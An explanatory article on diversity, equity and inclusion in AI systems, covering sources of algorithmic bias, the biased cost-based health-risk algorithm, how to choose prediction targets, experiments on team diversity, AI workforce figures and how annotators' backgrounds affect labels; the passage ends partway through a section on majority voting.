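# Social justice in AI: diversity, equity and inclusion in the design and deployment of AI systems

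## What diversity, equity and inclusion mean for an AI system

Diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) refers to three concerns about how an institution deals with different groups of people: who is represented, whether their treatment and the outcomes are fair, and who can take part. In artificial intelligence (AI), the term covers the same concerns about systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, medical treatment or parole. The developer, which makes such a system, and the deployer, which uses it on people, are both responsible for it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm is a deployer.

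Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the main academic effort to study bias in computer systems to the 1990s. Wide public attention came only in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had marked Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) describes the movement that grew around such findings as a coalition of civil rights groups, academics and journalists that is a little over a decade old.

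### How an AI system comes to shape a decision

Until recently, most AI that could seriously affect individuals made predictions. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) lists the usual cases: a model estimates how well an applicant will do in a job, how likely a borrower is to default, whether a prisoner will reoffend within a set period, or whether a patient has a disease. A person or a fixed rule then acts on the estimate.

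Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, describe the life cycle of an imaginary loan-approval model. Before any applicant gets a result, the team designing the model chooses which people it is for (everyone in the state, say, or only people who have applied for loans before) and what to predict about them. Nobody can observe "creditworthiness" directly, so the team picks a measurable substitute, or proxy, such as a credit score or a record of repayment. Next it gathers data on a sample of people. Each record holds features, such as income, occupation and debts, and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to predict. With 1,000 records, the team might train the model on 600, use 100 to choose between versions, and hold back 300 for a final test.

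In training, an algorithm adjusts the model to minimize some overall measure of error between its predictions and the labels. Evaluation on the 300 unseen records then shows what mistakes remain, and people weigh those mistakes differently. Applicants worry about refusals to people who would have repaid, while lenders worry about approvals of people who will not. When the model is in use, it produces a score between 0 and 1, someone sets the cut-off for approval, and a loan officer reads the result on a screen. The people who apply by then may differ considerably from those in the original sample.

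A large language model, the technology behind chatbots, learns from a vast body of text how to continue a passage, and its developer usually tunes it further with people's ratings of its answers. It has no single decision to inform. Engelmann and Susser point out that it will describe any social group on request, guess at a user's background to tailor its replies, and play the part of a group's typical member. It may influence decisions indirectly, by shaping what a teacher or recruiter believes, or directly, if an employer asks it to rank applicants. It can also react to group membership that nobody has mentioned. Birhane's entry reports a 2024 finding by Hofmann and colleagues that language models made racist associations about African Americans from dialect alone, and that training on human feedback hid the problem without removing it.

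### Who gets what, who is represented, who has a say

Equity concerns who gets what. Amazon built a tool to screen résumés, found that it penalised women, and scrapped it. If the company had relied on the tool, women would have lost interviews to men for no good reason.

Diversity concerns who is represented among the people who make an AI system and in the data used to build it. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train and test image recognition, is meant to cover all kinds of natural images. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of its pictures came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. Models trained on it were markedly worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in photographs from India or Pakistan.

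Inclusion concerns who can use a system and who has a say in its design. Sasha Costanza-Chock, a design scholar who is nonbinary and transgender, opens *Design Justice* (2020) with an account of going through an airport body scanner. The operator must press a blue button for male or a pink one for female, and the software then compares the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex. If the operator presses "male", the scanner highlights Costanza-Chock's chest; if "female", the groin. Either way, Costanza-Chock is then searched by hand. The fault lies in the two-button screen, which offers no correct choice, so more data on male and female bodies would not fix it. Travellers whom the screen does not fit also had no evident part in designing it.

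These concerns have a longer history in political philosophy. John Rawls asked what principles people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", knowing general facts about the world but not their own talents, race, sex or class. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry, his answer begins with equal basic liberties, followed by fair equality of opportunity, and treats economic inequalities as just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This theory of distributive justice is close to what equity means for a lending or hiring model, but the fit is imperfect because Rawls wrote about a society's basic institutions, not single decisions within them.

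Iris Marion Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, argued that distribution is too narrow an account of justice, which also includes decision-making procedures, the division of labour and culture. She held that a group can be oppressed without an identifiable oppressor, through the ordinary rules and habits of "a well-intentioned liberal society". The airport scanner is a fair example. Nancy Fraser (2005), in *Re-Framing Justice in a Globalizing World*, gave these ideas a common test called parity of participation, which requires social arrangements to let everyone take part in social life as peers. People may be unable to do so because they lack resources (a failure of distribution), because prevailing values give them low standing (a failure of recognition), or because political rules and boundaries deny them a voice (a failure of representation). Engelmann and Susser repeat Fraser's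 example of a Black Wall Street banker who has money but cannot get a taxi to stop because he lacks standing.

Fraser uses "representation" to mean political voice, which belongs under inclusion, while AI researchers mostly use it to mean a group's presence in data or its portrayal in a system's output.

Design justice, an idea that grew out of a network of designers and community organisers to which Costanza-Chock belongs, brings these ideas together. Costanza-Chock describes its goals as a fairer distribution of design's benefits and burdens, meaningful participation in design decisions (the aim of participatory design), and recognition of community design traditions that professionals tend to overlook.

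### Kinds of harm and kinds of discrimination

Researchers usually divide the harms that AI systems cause into allocative and representational harms. An allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly withholds a good or an opportunity from some people, as a biased résumé screener does. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives the example of search engines that returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Each kind of harm can contribute to the other. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) argues that pictures that leave women out of leadership reinforce a stereotype and may also contribute to unfair hiring.

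Researchers have studied allocative harm far more than representational harm, partly because it is easier to count. For language models, *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) adds "capability fairness", which means that a model performs equally well for different groups or that any difference is justified. Speech recognition that performs worse in less common languages would fail this test.

Representational harm is also hard to fix by making portrayals more accurate. Engelmann and Susser observe that members of a group often disagree about which portrayals are accurate, and that even an accurate one can help keep the group subordinate. They would ask instead whether an output lowers people's standing as equals. That seems the better question, but engineers cannot compute the answer, and Engelmann and Susser accept that only public argument can settle it.

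Discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Both concern protected groups, which are groups of people who share a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law restricts discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of such a trait, as when a lender deducts points from women's scores. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens one group more than another, regardless of intent. For example, a lender that requires a high income from every applicant may cause disparate impact if one group has more difficulty getting well-paid work.

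People also belong to several groups at once, and courts have failed to account for this. Costanza-Chock retells a case that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used in 1989 to introduce the idea of intersectionality. Black women sued General Motors for discrimination and lost. The court reasoned that the company hired women, who were white, and hired Black workers, who were men. A test that checks an AI system for sex bias and race bias separately can miss bias against Black women in the same way. Banks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* that AI may also reinforce group inequalities in ways that the law is poorly equipped to handle.

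### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag think that "the data is biased", a common explanation when a system treats groups unequally, hides more than it explains. They illustrate this with two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and notices that it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. The other builds a model to select laboratory technicians from their résumés, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model scores women lower. He also adds more women to the data, but nothing changes because the added ratings have the same skew against women.

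Suresh and Guttag therefore separate seven points at which harm can enter. The categories overlap, and one system can suffer from several.

| Source | How harm enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world correctly, and the world they describe is unequal. | Models that learn word meanings from news and web text tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men. |
| Representation bias | The sample holds too few people of some kind. | Perhaps 5% of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, so the model is less reliable for them. |
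| Measurement bias | A proxy is a poor stand-in, or a worse one for some groups. | Crime-prediction tools count arrests as crimes, although police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely. |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same data mean different things. | General language tools can take a local rapper's lyrics, in tweets by young people in Chicago, for threats. |
| Learning bias | A choice made in training widens the gap between groups. | Compressing a model to save space can cost the most accuracy on groups that are rare in the data. |
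| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the system will meet. | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard sets of face images, so tests on them missed how badly commercial tools handled such faces. |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose. | Courts have used scores meant to predict reoffending to help set the length of sentences. |

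The list is useful in practice because it rules out some remedies. Gathering more data may fix a thin sample, but it probably won't help with a bad proxy. Suresh and Guttag don't offer a checklist of fixes because, they say, no general set exists, and they accept that in some cases the right answer is not to deploy the system.

### Repair, refuse or object

The dominant response to unequal treatment by AI systems has been to repair the system by measuring the gap between groups, tracing its source, and changing the data, the training or the decision threshold. Suresh and Guttag's framework and software toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 support this work. One argument for repair is that a central, automated system is easier to measure than thousands of scattered human judgements. Narayanan, who co-wrote a standard textbook on the subject before moving on to other work, credits this approach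 with some results. Facebook changed how it targets advertisements, and a British police force altered a risk tool that singled out people from poorer neighbourhoods. But he judges the approach "only minimally effective" at preventing harm, and finds few cases where treating a harm as a problem of discrimination has led to an adequate remedy.

A second camp thinks repair addresses the wrong problem and wants to change who holds power over these systems, or to refuse some of them outright. Birhane's entry names several of its members. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin argues that racial bias is often built in rather than accidental, and the computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri wants people to ask how AI shifts power rather than whether it is fair. Costanza-Chock holds that designers should often decline to build a system at all. The economist Kasy (2024) takes a different approach in *Algorithmic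 bias and racial inequality*, arguing that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit, and that researchers should study how automated decisions affect people's welfare.

Narayanan gives this camp a good thought experiment. If ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, would it be just to lock people up before trial for crimes they might commit later? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry distinguishes the complaint that others get better treatment from the complaint that the treatment is wrong whatever others get. Bias tests can detect only the first. The camp's weak point is its claim that small repairs forestall deeper reform, which Narayanan considers hard to test. Ben Green's *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) falls somewhere between the two camps. Green still hopes that algorithms can support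 reform, but wants the field to look beyond isolated decisions to the social conditions around them.

Other critics object to the aims of DEI, on grounds of equal treatment or accuracy. The philosopher George Sher, whom Young quotes and disputes, argues that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so singling out the most visible ones is "mere favoritism". On this view, adjusting a score to help one group wrongs the individuals who lose by it. Solon Barocas, a leading fairness researcher, warned in 2017 that many fairness efforts might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people saw them that way. The US government's 2025 order against "woke AI" is a political version of the accuracy objection. In 2018, *Defining and Designing Fair Algorithms*, a tutorial at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, raised a related technical objection,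 warning that nearly all the prominent definitions of fairness can do serious damage when developers use them as targets. Birhane, who does not oppose DEI, adds that fairness measures often reach equality by making every group worse off.

Young replies to Sher that Black Americans or women are not arbitrary collections of people, because a common history and social status bind them. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook that Narayanan wrote with Barocas and Moritz Hardt, adds that race and sex have limited people's access to work, schooling, credit and housing all at once, which few other traits have done. The strength of the objection about accuracy depends more on the case. A model's measured accuracy is only its agreement with its labels. The hospital's hiring model could match the old ratings perfectly and still misjudge women, so a correction that lowered its score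 might bring it closer to the truth about who can do the work. The critics have a stronger point where the label records the outcome well, because moving the model away from it will usually mean more wrong predictions. Whoever wants that change owes the people it disadvantages a reason.

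## Deciding whether to build, and what to predict

The choice of proxy can disadvantage a group before a team has gathered any data. If a hospital wants to find patients who need extra help, but its proxy for need understates one group's needs, even a model that predicts the proxy perfectly will understate them.

### The health-risk algorithm

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The vendor was Optum, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between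 2013 and 2015. The team had unusually good access to the algorithm and could see its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and what later happened to the patients.

The algorithm calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

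The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia at the same scores.

The cause was the label the algorithm predicted, a patient's total medical costs for the coming year. It predicted these costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, the coming year's care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients, because Black patients got less of it. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely reasons, such as transport, work and childcare,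 distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An accurate forecast of costs was therefore bound to understate Black patients' needs, and checking how accurately the algorithm predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A working model would probably not close all of this gap, because it will make mistakes in predicting illness.

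A second experiment comes closer to what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new models, again without race, that differed only in the label they were trained to predict.

| Label | Black share of the highest-risk 3% | Share of all costs found in that 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in that 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
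| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether the change sacrificed accuracy depends on the programme's purpose. Someone who runs it mainly to save money has a reason to predict costs. Even then, total cost is a doubtful choice, because these programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises, and avoidable costs capture those better.

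Doctors helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Enrolled patients were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have made the group 26.9% Black.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This result came from development work, and the 2019 paper describes only a hope of including the new label in a later version of the product.

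Later work suggests the problem is common. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues report in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) that a badly chosen target was the most frequent cause of bias they found while working with dozens of health organisations. The organisations were not a random sample, so the true frequency is uncertain. One of their cases was the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every US emergency department uses to decide whom to see first. It combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of the resources a patient will use. At one large medical centre, it identified critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

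Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, compared the same three labels by a different method, estimating how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group. If that amount differs between Black and White patients labeled "high risk", the label is probably identifying different kinds of patients. They found a clear difference for both cost labels and no significant difference for chronic conditions.

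Spending is still a common prediction target. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* explains that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays private plans using a formula that predicts each member's spending. Spending is a more natural target there because the formula sets payments, but predicting it can still perpetuate past underspending on a group.

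### Unequal measurement and unequal history

Measurement bias occurs when a proxy is worse for some groups than for others. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), the first version of the seven-source framework, distinguishes it from ordinary error. If mistakes in the data are random, a model with enough data will learn roughly what it would have learned from correct records, but mistakes that fall mostly on one group do not average out.

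Some of these mistakes happen because one group is watched more closely than others. Managers who monitor one group of factory workers more strictly will record more errors in that group, which then seems to justify monitoring it even more. Other mistakes happen because assessments are less accurate for some groups. Doctors more often miss conditions in women when the main symptom is pain that the patient reports, so diagnosis records undercount the women who have these conditions. A proxy can also be too narrow, as when a college measures student success by grades and overlooks other ways in which some groups succeed.

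A model's features can have the same fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all helped to predict stroke. These have little to do with strokes but identify people who see doctors often. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score that uses family history, which is less complete in the records of some racial groups than others. A version without race underestimated the risk of Black participants. When the researchers added race, Black participants' share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Leaving race out of a model, as Optum did, therefore doesn't guarantee equal treatment.

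Historical bias can remain even when every record is correct. In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An image search for "CEO" that showed 5% women would have been accurate, but Google chose to show more. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give an example from lending in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (2020). Employers who discriminate against disabled people make it harder for them to repay loans, so even a flawless repayment record reflects that discrimination.

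People can disagree about whether a real difference between groups is a bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that the answer depends on a prior assumption. Someone who thinks the groups would be equal under fair conditions will see the difference as an effect of injustice, while someone who takes the data at face value will see it as a legitimate reason for unequal results. The data cannot show which assumption is right, so a team should state which one it is making.

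The hospital's cost data had both problems, because they accurately recorded unequal spending and measured need poorly. The illness data that replaced them also reflect past inequality, since poverty and worse care make people sicker, but in a programme that hands out help, this directs more of it to the people who were wronged. An insurer that used the same data to set prices would charge those people more. A team therefore has to judge a prediction target together with the decision it will inform.

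### How to test a proposed target

The first step is to name the real goal. In an example from Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook, an analyst asks a hospital team what its "risk engine" predicts, and the team answers "risk." The analyst learns more by asking what decision the score informs and what the person making it would ideally know. In this case, that is which patients will get worse without extra help.

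Next, the team lists the quantities it could actually predict and asks for whom each would be wrong. The playbook has several examples from health care:

| Real goal | What the tool predicts or measures | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find patients who will choose to skip an appointment | Any missed appointment | It counts people who could not get there. |
| Find who will develop a disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance bill | The chance of getting a code varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance. |
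| Judge how bad a patient's knee arthritis is | What a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups. |
| Decide who can live at home without help | Physical mobility | The same limitation is harder to live with on a low income. |

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a similar case in welfare fraud. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraud, which requires intent, but used inaccurate claims as its proxy, and these include honest mistakes. Independent investigations later found that the model made more errors for some groups, defined by traits such as age and disability.

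A team should also ask whose outcomes are missing from its data. A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists the same problem in medical testing, child welfare, hiring and policing. One of Obermeyer's partners wanted to find people with dangerously high blood sugar and saw that the usual approach treats anyone without a test result as healthy. The partner trained its model only on people who had been tested, applied it to everyone, and planned to send home test kits to the untested people with the highest predicted risk.

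The last step is to compare the candidate labels. The team sorts people by the model's score and plots the best available measure of the real goal at each score, with a separate line for each group. If the lines differ, equal scores mean different things for different groups. The team then retrains the model on each candidate label and repeats the plot. No single measure captures health, so Obermeyer and colleagues used several. They concede that each has gaps, and even blood pressure readings exist only for patients who come in.

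These checks work only if someone has first named the real goal, because a model can predict the wrong thing very well. Coston offers a partial statistical safeguard. The team picks one or more acceptable proxies, *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ, and a quantity *Z* that the model should not be predicting, such as race. It adjusts the model's scores to fit each outcome in turn and measures the average error. The model passes if the data give good evidence that

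error(*Z*) > error(*Y*ⱼ) for every acceptable proxy *Y*ⱼ.

In Coston's admissions example, the model passed the test for gender but not for race. Failing does not prove that a model is predicting race, since the test may have too little data to rule it out. Coston still thinks that after a failure, developers should reconsider the design of the task and whether prediction suits it.

### Whether to build at all

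One argument for refusing to build a system is that better predictions may serve a bad practice. Kusner and Loftus write that more accurate predictive policing would leave many of the criminal legal system's ethical problems in place and could hide them. They suggest two warning signs: a trait such as ethnicity influences nearly every piece of information the model would use, or earlier attempts to remove a bias failed because people changed their behaviour to get round them.

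Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI for Abolition?* that blaming bias on poor datasets hides the power a few well-resourced developers have to decide what gets built. They began their own project by asking nine practitioners of restorative and transformative justice, who try to repair harm without punishment, what they would want technology to do.

A system can also fail because its designers ignored part of the social setting in which it is used. Andrew Selbst and colleagues described five such "abstraction traps" in 2019. In the "framing trap", developers evaluate a model as if it acted alone, although judges or officials decide what to do with its output. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of risk scores in Kentucky, where evaluating the tool in isolation had produced very unrealistic expectations of its benefits. The other four traps are moving a tool to a setting it was not made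 for, reducing fairness to a formula, ignoring how a new tool changes the behaviour of people around it, and assuming that the solution must be technical. An example of a non-technical solution is for a clinic to pay for transport when patients miss appointments because they have none.

The usual reply is that people already make these decisions and may make them worse. St George's, a British medical school, withdrew an admissions algorithm that screened out women and racial minorities, but the algorithm had learned to do this from the school's own past decisions, so withdrawing it did not by itself make admissions fair. In the health-risk study, too, a model with a better target would have enrolled more Black patients than the doctors did. The reply depends on a factual claim that has to be checked in each case by comparing the proposed system with the current process. It also does not answer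 the objection that nobody, human or machine, should make the decision.

A team will find it easier to stop if it agrees on its reasons before it has spent much money. Reasonable grounds include:

- Nobody can say what decision the prediction will inform, or what an ideal prediction would tell the person who makes it.
- Every available proxy errs against the same group, and the organisation cannot collect anything better.
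- The system does not do its job. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone tested it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a test on 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.
- Retraining does not reduce the bias enough. Obermeyer and colleagues advise suspending such a system until there is a fix, or dropping it.
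- The main objection is to the decision itself, which no improvement in the model would meet.

*A "Do No Harm" Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* turns this kind of judgement into a formal decision about whether to launch a medical AI system, and uses the cost-based health algorithm as an example of a "no-go".

In most known cases, organisations abandoned a system only after building or using it. St George's withdrew its algorithm after using it, Amazon scrapped a résumé tool it had already built, which marked down applicants from women's colleges, and Amsterdam gave up its welfare-fraud model after a live pilot. Organisations that reject an idea at the start rarely say so publicly, so it is hard to know how often this happens or whether they were right.

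## Who builds and labels the system

The engineers who design a model and the annotators who label or rate its training data both shape it before anyone uses it. In its guidelines on diversity and inclusion in AI, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, advises that data science teams be as diverse as the populations their systems will affect. There is little evidence that such teams build fairer systems. There is better evidence that annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, although the average differences are often small.

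### How a diverse team might help

People may notice failures that affect them. An engineer whom airport scanners regularly misread, as they do Costanza-Chock, would probably question a screen with only two buttons. *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 professionals on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. The interviewees said diverse teams were better at spotting bias and questioning assumptions. Practitioners in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) treated a team of similar people as a warning sign. Both studies record what developers believe, and neither compared the systems that different teams produced.

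A more diverse team might also choose a better problem to solve. Someone who had struggled to get medical care might have objected that low spending does not mean good health, and steered the hospital's algorithm away from predicting costs. This is plausible but hard to test, because a researcher would have to compare whole projects from the start. When managers or clients choose the problem, as they often do, hiring different engineers may change little.

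Diversity could help statistically too, if people from different backgrounds make different mistakes. Suppose two engineers build separate models whose errors have the same variance, *σ*² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and a correlation of *ρ*. If someone averages the two sets of predictions, the variance of the remaining error is

*σ*²(1 + *ρ*) / 2.

Averaging the two models halves the variance if their mistakes are unrelated (*ρ* = 0) but does not reduce it if their mistakes are identical (*ρ* = 1). It cannot remove an error that both models share, so if both underrate women by five points, the average does too.

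### An experiment with 400 engineers

The best test so far is a field experiment with about 400 AI engineers, which Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) describe in *Biased Programmers?* Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from the biographical details on a job application. The algorithms then made 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 people who were not in the training data. The data came from an international OECD survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew everyone's true score. They also included pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender, to see whether gender changed the prediction.

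The researchers assigned the engineers to four groups at random.

| Group | What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Training data from a sample skewed against women | The baseline for comparison |
| Better data | Representative training data | Less biased predictions |
| Reminder | The skewed data and a non-technical reminder about possible bias | More accurate predictions, mainly because errors scattered less and not because bias fell |
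| Guidance | The skewed data, the reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting for skewed samples | Engineers who understood the paper reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their algorithms were worse than the reminder group's |

In their registered plan for the trial, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed sample as a "dataset of convenience" containing people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. A model trained on it learns from too few examples of women with high scores.

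The researchers also varied the rewards at random within each group. Under the plan, students faced a higher or lower accuracy threshold for passing the assignment, and earned more or less extra credit for the same improvement. These incentives had more effect on engineers with the representative data, who also worked more hours. Cowgill and colleagues attribute one-third of the benefit of better data to this extra effort, and the rest presumably came from the data itself.

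The researchers found no evidence that programmers who were women, belonged to minorities, or scored low on a test of implicit gender bias wrote less biased code. But errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly among men, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy in a way that averaging two men's did not. This supports the statistical argument for diversity, but not the idea that a woman engineer will by herself produce a fairer model. The technology news site VentureBeat initially misreported the study under a headline calling white men the worst at reducing AI bias, and later corrected it.

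The setting limits how far these results apply. Most of the engineers were attending a university machine-learning bootcamp and had an average of 1.2 years of work experience, and another 60 were more experienced freelancers. Only about 5% of the engineers were Black or Latino, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference specific to them. The researchers chose the target and dataset, so the experiment did not test whether a diverse team would have chosen better ones. The "teams" were only averages of separate models, whereas members of a real team usually build one model together and may talk each other into the same mistake.

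*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much smaller experiment, in which 27 pairs of software students ranked 24 proposed features for an AI lending system. Eight features promoted fair treatment, eight put it at risk (one flagged applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny), and eight were neutral. In 13 of the pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+. These pairs rejected an average of 5.23 of the risky features, compared with 4.29 for the other pairs. But they gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, 1.69 against 2.21, so they may simply have been stricter overall. Their combined score was 6.92 out of a possible 16, against 6.50 for the other pairs. These results don't support a claim as strong as the title's. The sample was too small for significance tests, and the researchers chose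 sexual orientation as the trait to analyse only after the task, because it split the pairs evenly.

### Who works in AI

Who gets AI jobs is a question of equity, whether or not a diverse workforce changes the product. LinkedIn found that women made up 26% of US hires into AI jobs in 2025 and 50% of hires into other jobs. The typical AI posting listed pay of about $177,000, compared with $80,000 for other jobs. Women's share is lower in the most influential roles. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that women make up 18% of new "members of technical staff", a common title for researchers and engineers at AI labs. Across 27 countries, women hold 13% of top AI leadership posts at AI companies, according to LinkedIn.

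In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, reported that women were 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black employees were 2.5% of Google's whole workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's. LinkedIn's figures measure different things, so we can't tell from comparing the two sets whether women's share has risen.

Companies have cut back their diversity programmes. Meta told staff in January 2025 that it was ending its diversity programmes for hiring, training and choosing suppliers, and Google dropped its hiring targets for under-represented groups the next month. By August 2026 most of the largest US companies had made major changes to explicit diversity requirements for their boards, according to Human Resources Director's *U.S. boardrooms are rapidly dropping diversity rules* (2026). *Companies that roll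 back DEI don't perform better financially, study says* (Colvin, 2026) covers research that found no financial gain from these cuts, but that finding doesn't show whether the cuts affect the fairness of what the companies build.

Figures on race and sex will also become harder to find. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, has required companies with at least 100 employees to report the make-up of their workforce each year. In July the agency voted 2–1 to end this requirement, as Olson and Savage report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage stereotyping and push employers to discriminate to diversify their workforce. Civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose an important tool for finding patterns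 of discrimination. The final rule came on 8 December, according to *Department of Labor Eliminates Reporting of Critical Workforce Composition Data* (2026), a press release from As You Sow, a shareholder group that opposes the rule. Without the reports, outsiders will struggle to check whether ending diversity programmes has changed who gets hired.

### How annotators' backgrounds change the labels

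Annotators decide whether a comment is toxic, whether a chatbot's reply is safe, or which of two answers is better. For a language model, those ratings help determine which answers its training rewards.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies on gender-related topics. Men rated the replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on different groups' ratings. Copies trained on women's ratings improved on toxicity by 3.4 percentage points more than copies trained on men's.

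*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset in which 637 people rated the harm in 1,000 AI-generated images. The team recruited roughly equal numbers of raters from 30 groups, each a combination of sex, age band and ethnicity. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. It was 0.57 for Black raters compared with White raters, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. These gaps may be larger than they would be for ordinary images, because the team deliberately chose images that had divided earlier raters.

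Combinations of traits, such as race and age, mattered more than single traits. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with outsiders, so a score above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders. Black raters as a whole scored 1.12, while those aged 18 to 27 scored 1.39, a difference that a developer would miss by comparing raters by race alone.

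Most disagreement, though, is between individuals. In the study by Ali and colleagues, agreement on toxicity was 0.38 among women and the same among men, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One woman on a panel of raters therefore cannot represent women in general. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier findings that raters' individual habits or moral values predict their safety labels better than demographics do, although this information is expensive to collect.

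### What majority voting removes

Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's reply, and the three women find it demeaning but the seven men do not. A majority vote labels the reply acceptable, so a model trained on that label gets no information about the women's objections.

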